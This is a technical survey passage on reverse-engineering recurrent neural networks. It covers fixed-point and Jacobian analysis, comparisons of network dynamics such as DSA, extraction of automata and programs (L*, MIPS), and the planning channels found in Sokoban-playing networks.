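Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared geometry with fixed points on a large scale in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. For each of three tasks, they trained 96 configurations (four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four regularization strengths) from 30 random seeds each, giving 2,880 networks per task. In the flip-flop task, a network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and must keep reporting the last pulse on each. The other tasks were to produce a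 sine wave of a requested frequency and to add up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

Geometry varied with the architecture and activation function. On the adding task, trained networks could even resemble untrained ones more than they resembled trained networks with different activation functions, according to a standard measure based on correlations between linear combinations of units.

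The fixed points varied much less. A typical flip-flop network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered signs, and unstable ones between them that steered the state from one memory to another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew each network's fixed points as a graph, with arrows showing the probability of moving from one to another, and the graphs were very similar across architectures. But they had first discarded the networks that didn't have the most common number of fixed points. These made up less than 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to have different graphs.

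On the adding task, all architectures stored the total along an approximate line of fixed points. Plain RNNs had a single eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks had many. A smooth change of coordinates preserves eigenvalues, so the gated networks can't be plain ones in different coordinates, even though Maheswaranathan and colleagues reasonably describe the strategy as essentially the same.

### Comparing networks by their dynamics

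Fixed points describe a network only at particular places. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) to compare whole trajectories. It stacks each recorded state with several earlier ones, because a nonlinear system can look nearly linear when described by enough of its recent history. It then fits a matrix that predicts the next stacked vector from the current one. Given matrices A₁ and A₂ for two networks, the distance is

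min over Q of ‖A₁ − QA₂Q⁻¹‖

where Q ranges over rotations and reflections. The two transition matrices in the memory example are at distance zero, because M there is a reflection apart from its scale. DSA also rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance. If the analysis keeps all directions, this reduces any linear change of coordinates to a rotation or reflection.

Ostrow and colleagues tested dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) on 240 flip-flop networks. A classifier could identify a network's architecture from geometric distances, but did little better than chance with DSA distances, which were close to zero. They also bent the ring formed by another network's stable states. The DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, on a scale from 0 to π. When they cut the ring open into a line, the distance rose to almost π/2.

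DSA handles other curved relabellings less well. Godara and colleagues studied a rule that moves every point between 0 and 1 a fixed fraction of the way towards the middle, and relabelled the interval with increasingly wavy functions. The dynamics were conjugate throughout, yet the DSA distance, adjusted for matrix size, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. Their own method considers only alignments that come from a relabelling of states, and its distance stayed at or below about 0.08. But they had given it a family of functions that included the correct relabelling, and someone comparing two trained networks won't usually have such a family.

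DSA's approach can also make the opposite error and match systems that differ. A shift by one place leaves only two endless records of coin tosses unchanged, all heads and all tails. For a three-sided die, it leaves three records unchanged, so the two systems can't be conjugate. Godara and colleagues prove that the full, infinite-dimensional linear descriptions of these systems nevertheless match under a generalized rotation, so fitting larger matrices would not fix the error.

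### The same task from different seeds

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 RNNs on four tasks, with 50 seeds per condition. The tasks were the flip-flop task, the sine-wave task, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. Training stopped soon after a network reached a fixed error threshold, so all networks on a task performed about equally well.

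They use "solution degeneracy" to mean how much such networks still differ. They measured it in the dynamics (using DSA), in the recurrent weights (after finding the best reordering of units), and in the errors the networks made when the trial or the delay was twice as long as in training.

| What increased | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in error on longer trials |
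|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | fell | rose | fell |
| Feature learning | fell | rose | rose |
| Network width | fell | fell | fell |
| Penalty for dense or high-rank weights | fell | fell | fell |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features from the random ones it started with. In ordinary RNNs, increasing the width can weaken feature learning and make the dynamics more varied. To isolate the effect of width, Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rates to keep feature learning roughly constant.

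DSA distances between networks averaged about ten times those between two sets of trajectories from the same network, so sampling noise does not explain the differences in dynamics. This is compatible with the near-zero distances that Ostrow and colleagues found, because small differences can still exceed the noise, and the scale of DSA depends on its settings. The results of Godara and colleagues suggest that some of the distance between networks trained from different seeds could come from a nonlinear change of coordinates rather than a different mechanism. The decline in distance on harder tasks might therefore mean fewer mechanisms or merely more similar coordinates.

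The weight measure is also imperfect, because it allows for reordered units but not for flipped signs. It therefore counts some tanh networks with identical behaviour as different.

The feature-learning row matters most for predicting what a network will do outside its training conditions. Networks with more similar dynamics on the training task differed more from one another on longer trials. Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting, because average errors on the longer trials also rose on three of the four tasks.

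Other work has found networks that differ by more than a change of coordinates. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical hyperparameters reached qualitatively different solutions. After the researchers simplified the dynamics, these solutions fell into a few types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes several internal structures that arose from one task and one loss function, and recommends checking any proposed mechanism across many training runs.

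Training from more seeds may still miss some solutions, because ordinary training favours others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalized each for activity that a linear map could predict from the activity of earlier ones. On every task tested, the later networks stopped using stable fixed points and slowly changing states for memory, and tended to hold information in directions that kept shifting over time. Some of them did better than the usual solutions under difficult conditions outside the training data. The shared fixed points reported in 2019 are therefore a good first guess about a network trained in the ordinary way, but a network can do well on these kinds of tasks without them.

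## Analysing recurrent networks through their fixed points

Fixed points survive any smooth relabelling of the state, so they are a natural place to start explaining a trained network. In a state with hundreds of numbers, though, nobody knows in advance where they are. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced the search method that later studies treat as standard. It is easiest to follow on a network with one number:

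h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)

### Finding the points

The first step is to hold the input constant, because changing it changes the update and therefore the fixed points. At x = 0, this network has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.96. Any positive state moves toward 0.96 and any negative state toward −0.96, so the network can store one sign. Running the network would reveal these two points but not the one at 0, which separates the two memories.

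The second step is to minimise the squared distance between a state and its successor:

q(h) = |f(h, x) − h|²

The quantity q is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. Minimising it follows a different path from the network's own. Starting from 0.3, the network moves up to 0.96, while a search that moves downhill on q goes to 0 and so finds the boundary.

A search can end at any of several minima, so Sussillo and Barak repeat it from many states that the network visits during its task. They keep fixed points, where q is zero to within numerical precision, and slow points, where q is small but positive.

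Slow points matter because the state can still move slowly through a region after the fixed points there have disappeared. If we raise the input of the one-number network, the fixed points that were at −0.96 and 0 move towards each other, then meet and vanish when the input is about 0.533. Such a qualitative change at a critical value is called a bifurcation. At an input of 0.55, only the positive fixed point is left, but near −0.72 the state still moves by less than 0.01 per step. A state that starts at −0.96 takes 26 steps to become positive. Sussillo and Barak call the leftover minimum of q a ghost.

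### Reading the Jacobian

The third step is to compute the Jacobian J at each point. A small displacement δ from a fixed point becomes approximately Jδ one step later. Along an eigenvector of J, each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue λ. The displacement decays if |λ| is below 1, grows if |λ| is above 1, and persists if |λ| is close to 1. Complex eigenvalues add a rotation. In the one-number network with no input, the eigenvalue is 2 at the boundary and 0.17 at each memory, so each step doubles a small displacement from the boundary and shrinks one from a memory to about a sixth of its size. A fixed point with some decaying and some growing directions is a saddle.

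An eigenvalue translates into a memory time through

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

For a decaying direction, τ is the number of steps after which 37% of a displacement remains. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives about 9.5 steps, 0.99 gives about 100, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. Small errors in an eigenvalue close to 1 therefore change τ a lot. For example, 0.995 gives twice the τ of 0.99.

A network can also remember inputs for much longer than its eigenvalues suggest. In a chain of 100 units where each unit copies the previous one's value at every step, all the eigenvalues are zero, which suggests instant forgetting. Yet an input travels down the chain intact and stays readable until it leaves the last unit. The chain's recurrent weight matrix is non-normal, meaning it has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) compares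 chains with orthogonal networks, whose eigenvalues all have size 1. With noise or a nonlinearity, a linear decoder recovered past inputs better from the chain.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem is the usual theoretical support for this kind of analysis. It applies to hyperbolic fixed points, where no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. It guarantees that the nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation in some region around the point, but it does not give the size of that region.

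It also does not cover points that are not hyperbolic. The updates h → h − h³ and h → h + h³ have the same linear approximation at zero, h → h, but small displacements shrink under the first and grow under the second. This complicates the study of memory, because a direction that holds information perfectly has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) acknowledge the gap in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, but add that it has not caused major problems in practice.

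The theorem does not cover slow points, so Sussillo and Barak instead require the linear term in the expansion of the update to be larger than both the drift at the slow point and the quadratic term. A displacement must therefore be large enough for the linear term to exceed the drift, but small enough for the quadratic term not to matter.

### Three small networks

Sussillo and Barak first applied the method to a flip-flop network with 1,000 units. Searches from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were the stable memories, 16 were saddles with a single growing direction, and the last two had four growing directions each and no obvious use. To test whether the saddles matter for switching, they gradually increased the size of one input pulse from 0 to 1. The state passed closer to a saddle with each increase, until the pulse was strong enough to send it to the other memory.

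The second network, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, which a constant input specified. For each frequency, the state circled a fixed point, and the linear dynamics around that point spiralled outward in two dimensions at almost exactly the target frequency. Although the state stayed far from any fixed point, the linear term was at least twice the quadratic term along all 51 loops. The linear approximation accounts for the frequency of the wave but not its height, because a growing linear oscillation never levels off.

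The third network received pulses at random times and had to output the average of the last two, so it had to store two numbers. Its 100-unit state had only two true fixed points, but the search also found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. States on the sheet drifted visibly over 1,000 seconds, while a typical trial lasted about 30 seconds.

Sussillo and Barak also tested whether the linear pieces could replace this network. At each moment, they used the linear approximation at the nearest of 2,000 slow points, and they compared the result of a single pulse with the real network's. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the previous value into the older slot. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, for pulses between about −1 and 1. The approximation therefore captured the storing operation well and the moving operation only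 roughly.

### A line attractor in review classifiers

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a language task in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained plain RNNs and three gated types (LSTM, GRU and the simpler UGRNN) to classify text as positive or negative. They used three datasets, made up of 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they analysed the network that did best on validation data.

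Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its states, far fewer than were needed before training. With the input set to zero, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve nearly parallel to the direction the output layer reads. When the researchers started the network at states from the test reviews and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

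This is an approximate line attractor. A true line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points. If something pushes the state off the line, it returns to the line, but if something moves it along the line, it stays at its new position. The state's position along the line can therefore store a running score.

The Jacobians show how words change the score. Let J be the derivative of the update with respect to the state, and K its derivative with respect to the input. In the linear approximation, the effect of a word x on the state k words later is

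JᵏKx = Σ λᵃᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · Kx), with λᵃᵏ meaning the a-th eigenvalue raised to the power k

Kx is the immediate change the word makes to the state. The left eigenvector ℓₐ determines how much of that change enters memory a, the eigenvalue determines how much of it remains after k words, and the right eigenvector rₐ is the direction in which the state stores it.

In the Yelp network, the slowest memory had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The average review was about 175 words long. The slowest memory's right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along this line, and neutral words hardly moved the state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found nearly the same arrangement across architectures and datasets, although the plain RNN trained on Yelp also had an unstable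 oscillation.

If this were the whole mechanism, the networks would essentially count positive and negative words and ignore their order. A bag-of-words classifier does the same, so its accuracy is a useful comparison.

| Test accuracy (%) | Bag of words | Plain RNN | UGRNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| IMDB | 88.5 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
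| Stanford Sentiment | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 80.3 | 80.1 |

On IMDB, the bag-of-words classifier beat all four networks, so counting could explain their accuracy. On Yelp, the gated networks scored about two points higher than the classifier. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that these networks also handle phrases such as "not bad" using a mechanism their analysis did not find.

The linear approximation reproduced single steps better than whole reviews. Using the nearest fixed point, it predicted the next state with an error of about 10% of the state's size. But much of an accumulator's state carries over from one step to the next, so a rule that predicted no change might also have a small error. Over many steps, the errors built up and the approximate trajectory diverged from the LSTM's. The linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained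 directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the original, so a linear memory is enough for most of the task.

The study also does not test whether moving the state along the line partway through a review changes the verdict. The evidence that the network uses the line is that the line aligns with the output layer and with the effects of words.

### A line, or one point with a slow approach

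A search that accepts slow points can make a single fixed point look like a line of them. Suppose a memory follows h → 0.999h, which has a time constant of about 1,000 steps and one fixed point, at zero. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted a state if its squared movement, averaged over all units, was below 10⁻⁸. In a network of 256 units, any state up to 1.6 from zero along this slow direction would meet that criterion.

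The nearly linear review classifier described earlier is such a case. In the final version of that study, *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) point out that their linear models have a single fixed point with one very slow decay, and that they use "line attractor" only in a functional sense. A decay factor of 0.999 per word preserves 84% of the score over a 175-word review, so the difference from a true line attractor hardly matters. Over 10,000 neutral words, the score would vanish with a single fixed point, whereas a true line attractor would preserve it.

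Whether a continuous attractor forms can depend on the training data. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained RNNs to determine, from noisy observations, which side of each of several lines a hidden point in a plane was on. Using the Sussillo–Barak search, they found a two-dimensional sheet of fixed points, each with two directions in which perturbations persisted, so the networks had learned to store an estimate of the hidden point's position. When they trained a network without input noise, the sheet did not form. They argue that noise makes the right degree of confidence depend on the distance to each line, so the network has to learn distances as well as sides.

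### Networks trained to be easier to analyse

Standard fixed-point analysis doesn't specify which fixed point to use for a given state, and choosing the nearest is a guess. Smith and colleagues tried to remove both this guess and the separate search for fixed points with a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, or JSLDS. They train the RNN together with a second network, which receives the current state and returns a point to linearise around. The JSLDS then takes one linear step, using the RNN's Jacobians at that point, and repeats this from the new state.

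The training loss has four parts. Two measure how well the RNN and the JSLDS each do the task. The third penalises chosen points that are not fixed points of the RNN, and the fourth penalises differences between the two systems' states. After training, the JSLDS can run through an entire sequence on its own, whereas errors in the standard approximation build up so quickly that Smith and colleagues compared it only one step at a time.

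On the flip-flop task, the JSLDS followed whole trajectories with much less error than the standard approximation made on single steps. But training a GRU jointly with a JSLDS changed the solution the GRU learned. An ordinary GRU had the usual stable fixed points at the corners with saddles between them, while the jointly trained GRU had eight marginally stable points, each with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1. A looser search threshold, which also admits points where the state moves faster, revealed more marginally stable points between these eight. Joint training led to the new solution even when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of a fully trained ordinary GRU.

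The method is therefore safer for building an interpretable network than for explaining an existing one. On a second task, which required adding up one of two noisy signals depending on context, joint training left the solution mostly unchanged. Both kinds of network used one line attractor per context, and the left eigenvector selected the relevant signal and was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant one.

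Brenner and Koppe instead use an almost-linear RNN, whose update is exactly linear within each region of its state space. Only P of the units are nonlinear, and each of these replaces negative values with zero, so their signs divide the state space into 2ᴾ regions. Unless an eigenvalue equals 1, a region has at most one fixed point, which can be found by solving a linear equation. With ten nonlinear units, solving 1,024 equations would give a complete list of fixed points, which a numerical search cannot guarantee.

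The number of nonlinear units a network needs also gives information about the task. On film reviews, networks with no nonlinear units did about as well as networks with 100. A linear network provably cannot add two marked numbers in a long stream, but including one nonlinear unit reduced the error by orders of magnitude. The hidden state then drifted at a steady rate and jumped at the marked numbers, when it briefly entered a different region. One nonlinear unit was also enough for near-perfect accuracy on tasks where a rule cue changes the correct response to the same stimulus, while linear networks performed at chance.

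A list of fixed points would miss the mechanism that one network used to solve a memory task. The task was to remember eight symbols for 200 steps and then repeat them, and networks with one nonlinear unit often did so perfectly. In the network that Brenner and Koppe examined, the state kept moving during the delay, and without input it settled into a cycle of 100 states. The symbols determined where the state joined the path into this cycle, so the network could recover them from the state's position when the cue arrived. A search for such a cycle would have to look for states that return to themselves after 100 steps.

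Networks may commonly hold memories in changing activity when they need to resist noise and save energy. Ritter and Chadwick (2026), in *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, optimised networks for robust, energy-efficient working memory and found that their activity rotated in many dimensions. The journal judged the evidence incomplete, partly because the networks were linear and trained for one kind of task.

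### Where the analysis runs out

A failed search doesn't prove that a fixed point is absent. Starting from states that the network visits makes the search more relevant, but it may then miss points that matter only under unfamiliar inputs. This seriously limits its use for predicting how networks, including the trained reservoirs discussed in later sections, will behave outside their training conditions.

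Fixed points are harder to use when the input changes. If the one-number network is at −0.96 and receives an input of 0.55 for 25 steps, it returns to −0.96 afterwards. If the input lasts 26 steps, it goes to 0.96 instead. The fixed points at zero input show where the boundary is, but not how long the input takes to push the state across it. When a network reads text, each word applies a different update with its own fixed points, and the state may never get near any of them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised around zero input and got the same results with the average word vector, but that average was almost zero. Sussillo and Barak left inputs that vary during the analysis to future work.

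Researchers also have to choose which directions of the state to plot. Plots of the first three principal components, the directions with the most variance, showed the flip-flop's memories. The input pulses moved the state in other directions, so the researchers needed a second view to see how a switch happened. *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that represent more features than the state has units, so the features overlap. Having to remember past inputs crowds the same space further. Sussillo and Barak deliberately used simple tasks and did not claim that the method would work on higher-dimensional ones.

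When an RNN models another system, such as a recorded brain, a correct analysis of the network can still be wrong about that system. Testing this requires data from a system with known dynamics. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022) describes a method that simulates a chaotic system with 3 or 10 variables, mixes these into the firing rates of 10 or 100 artificial neurons, and generates random spikes at those rates. A model given only the spikes can then be compared with the original system. The Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark by Versteeg and colleagues (2025), cited in *JEDI* (2026), provides simulated datasets and quality metrics for such models.

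Fixed-point analysis reveals very little about Mamba. If a layer receives the same input at every step, each state component follows h → exp(Δa)h + ΔBx. Because a is negative, this map has exactly one fixed point, ΔBx / (1 − exp(Δa)), which is always stable. Once the first layer settles, the next receives a nearly constant input and settles too. A pure Mamba network that reads the same token repeatedly therefore approaches the same state regardless of what it read before.

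The layer's memory depends entirely on how slowly its state approaches the fixed point. The time constant of a component is 1/(Δ|a|), which for a = −1 is 100 tokens at Δ = 0.01 and a third of a token at Δ = 3. Since Δ changes with every token, no single set of eigenvalues describes the layer. Brenner and Koppe raise a related difficulty. In models such as S4, the nonlinear operations sit between the layers, which makes it harder to connect the fixed points and eigenvalues of the recurrence to what the whole network computes.

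## Extracting automata and programs from recurrent networks

Fixed-point analysis shows where a network's state settles and how it moves near those points. Extraction methods are meant to produce an automaton or program that anyone can run alongside the network to compare the two on new inputs.

The simplest such object is a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states, a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol, and an output for each state. Parity needs two states, even and odd. A 1 switches between them, and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. To check whether a network implements this automaton, one must also specify which hidden states count as even and which as odd.

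Strictly speaking, any RNN on a real computer is a finite automaton. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) points out that a state of D numbers with k bits each can take at most 2^(kD) values. For 100 numbers of 32 bits, that is 2^3200, so extraction is useful only if far fewer states are enough.

### Grouping hidden states

In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues recorded a network's hidden states on many sequences, grouped similar ones into clusters, and treated each cluster as a state of an automaton. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) recounts that this worked very well on simple artificial languages. It also cites a 1996 proof by Casey that an RNN which robustly models a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its states to match the automaton. The proof does not cover networks that are right only on short sequences.

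The clusters are difficult to choose in advance. One early method divides the range of every unit into equal intervals, which gives 2^50 cells for 50 units with two intervals each. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried this method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. It had not finished after 1,000 seconds and had often produced more than 60,000 states. Coarser clusters can merge hidden states that lead to different outputs, and the method has no step to detect this.

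Sometimes training itself groups hidden states into the states of a finite automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe (*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, 2025) trained a 100-unit RNN to compute the parity of all sequences of up to 10 symbols, and extracted an automaton after every pass through the data. At first, the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each training sequence. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge until only finitely many were left, and the network then gave correct answers at every length tested, up to 10,000.

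They argue that hidden states merge because nearby states produce similar outputs. If two states require the same outputs and one already gives the right answer, moving the other towards it reduces the error. In their theory, two states merge only if they require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition.

### Querying the network with L*

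L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, builds an automaton without clustering, using two kinds of query. A membership query gets the output for one sequence, which can be found by running the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all sequences and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample.

Suppose a network has learned a faulty version of parity. It stops counting 1s at two and outputs 1 only when the count is exactly one, so it computes parity correctly on every sequence of up to two symbols.

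L* starts with the empty sequence, on which the network outputs 0. Adding a 0 leaves the output at 0, but adding a 1 changes it to 1, so the sequence 1 needs a second state. The sequences 10 and 11 give 1 and 0, which match the outputs of the second and first states. L* now has a transition for every state and symbol, and proposes the two-state parity automaton.

A network that had really learned parity would pass the equivalence query at this point. This one fails on 111, for which the automaton gives 1 and the network gives 0. The automaton had put the empty sequence and 11 in the same state, but adding a 1 to each produces different outputs. L* therefore adds "followed by 1" as a test for all sequences:

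| Sequence so far | Output now | Output after another 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

The rows are all different, so the new automaton has three states, for no 1s, one 1, and two or more 1s. It matches the network exactly, so L* has recovered the faulty rule that the network learned, as an explanation of the network should.

There is no direct way to answer an equivalence query for an RNN, so Weiss and colleagues search for counterexamples. They divide the hidden states into a few regions, build a rough automaton from those regions, and compare it with the automaton produced by L*. When the two disagree on a sequence, running the network on it shows which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the rough one is wrong, they split a region that had merged two different states and resume the search.

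They first applied this to GRU networks trained on seven standard test languages and recovered the correct automaton for each in under two seconds. They also trained GRUs of 50 to 500 units on random languages that required 10 states. The extracted automata agreed with their networks on about 99.9% of random sequences of length 1,000, although some extractions reached a 30-second time limit before finishing.

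The failed extractions were at least as informative as the successful ones. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but within seconds the search found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The search never produced a good automaton for this network, and one proposed automaton with 134 states was barely better than chance on the training set.

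### When agreement proves equivalence

In *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) give a computer-checked proof that, for any regular language, L* finishes and never returns an automaton larger than necessary, provided all counterexamples are genuine. The automaton is certain to be correct only if, in addition, every "no difference" answer to an equivalence query is true. Weiss and colleagues can guarantee genuine counterexamples, but they acknowledge that failing to find one doesn't prove equivalence.

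Finite testing can prove equivalence if the number of states is known. If two automata with m and n states agree on every sequence of up to m + n − 2 symbols, they agree on all sequences. We can prove this by grouping all m + n states by their current outputs, then splitting the groups by their outputs after one more symbol, then two, and so on. If a round splits no group, no later round will. We start with two groups, unless all outputs are the same, and end with at most m + n, so m + n − 2 rounds are enough.

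Parity has two states and the faulty network has three, so the bound is three symbols, the length of 111. This example also shows that van Rossem and Saxe overstate one result. They write that equivalence is guaranteed if the training data include all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton. For parity that length is two, and the faulty network gives the correct output on every sequence of up to two symbols without being equivalent to the parity automaton.

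The bound is too large to be practical for a real RNN. Even a network whose hidden state is a single 32-bit number may have 2^32 states, so comparing it with the parity automaton would mean testing every sequence of up to 4.3 billion symbols.

Looking inside a network can make a proof easy. For example, the tanh update from the discussion of error correction replaces h with −tanh(3h) after a 1 and with tanh(3h) after a 0. If h starts at 0.9 or more, or at −0.9 or less, its absolute value after the next step is at least tanh(2.7), or about 0.991. So h always stays in one of these two regions, switching regions after each 1 and remaining in the same region after each 0. This proves, without testing any sequences, that the network tracks parity at every length.

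### Turning hidden states into Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, an automated pipeline that converts small RNNs into Python programs. MIPS first searches for the smallest RNN that performs a task perfectly on a test batch. It then simplifies the weights, partly by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, and searches for a discrete code in the states.

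The hidden state may encode integers as points on an evenly spaced grid. For example, if a one-dimensional state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The other possibility is that the state encodes bits, with b bits appearing as 2^b clusters. In that case, MIPS tries every assignment of bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of assignments grows from 24 for two bits to about 21 trillion for four.

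Once every hidden state has a code, the network's update becomes a lookup table, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces it. For parity, the program keeps one bit and updates it to the exclusive-or of that bit and the input (1 if the two differ, 0 if they match). For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which encode an output bit and a carry bit, and the program is ordinary column-by-column addition.

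MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had discarded tasks that the RNNs failed to learn, so the other 30 are tasks where extraction failed. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

The MIPS paper describes two main causes of failure. In some networks, the states were close to a grid but noisy or distorted, and a few wrong integers in the lookup table kept MIPS from finding a formula. This happened with networks that computed the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers. Other networks, such as those that reported the most frequent number so far, used continuous quantities in their states, and no discrete code fitted them.

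Michaud and colleagues also used the verification language Dafny to prove that the binary addition program is correct for all 10-bit numbers. The proof does not cover the RNN the program came from, but for inputs this short, one could check the RNN directly by running it on all 1,048,576 pairs.

### A correct program for the wrong mechanism

An extracted program or automaton can describe a network's behaviour perfectly without describing how the network produces it. Michaud and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a language model current in January 2024, only examples of inputs and outputs, and it wrote correct programs for 19 of the 32 tasks that MIPS solved. A program's correctness on a task is therefore no evidence that it matches the network's mechanism.

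The same objection applies to L*. For the one-number model described at the start, it would return a two-state automaton that keeps only the latest input, although the hidden number stores the entire history.

There is more reason to think a MIPS program describes the mechanism, because its variables come from the hidden states, but the program also depends on the choice of coordinates. Michaud and colleagues obtained two different programs, both correct, from an RNN trained to add up the last five inputs, depending on whether they simplified the weights first. One program stores the five inputs and adds them, while the other updates five entangled variables using constants such as 480 and −187.

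The usual reply to this objection is to intervene on the hidden state. But if we replace the whole state with one that the network reaches after a different history, we learn nothing that we couldn't learn from inputs and outputs, because the network continues as though it had read that history. Changing only part of the state is more informative, because it tests whether the account correctly predicts how that part interacts with the rest.

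### Plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers have made many such partial edits to networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of how moves change the board. Their design, called DRC, has three recurrent layers that run three times before each move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board.

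In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The predicted directions formed routes that grew forward from boxes and backward from targets.

To test whether the network used these routes, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the state at squares on the short route, and the direction of travel at the start of the long one. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. Edits for box routes worked in 56% to 81% of levels. In most conditions, random edits of similar size worked in about 30% of cases or fewer.

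Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a separate DRC network with 1.29 million parameters and predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The player sometimes walked in circles before making a move, and the decoded plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. This suggests that the network had learned to gain time for computation.

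In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found that probes were unnecessary because individual channels hold the plan. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that carry paths. Some of these cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

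The weights between these channels show how a plan develops. Activity first appears next to boxes and targets. Kernels, which are small grids of weights, then copy it from each square to the next along the path, in both directions. Weaker kernels start turns. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along a path and erases it so that another route can form. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

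Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. A random 37 of the path channels still gave a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also edited channels to make the player take a different action:

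| What they edited | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 99% or more |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The probe for the player's movements predicted them fairly well, but editing the hidden state along the probe's direction rarely worked. Taufeeque and colleagues say probes are weak because they give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent-movement channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves that pushed one.

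Other edits tested the rules by which plans change. Making the negative activity at obstacles positive stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels. The rate was lower for short-term channels, at 48.9%, possibly because negative activity there also has other functions. Removing the weights between two competing directions left both routes active.

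The researchers also tested why the network prefers short routes. If paths grow until they connect, a short route should usually win because it connects first, without the network comparing lengths. The researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

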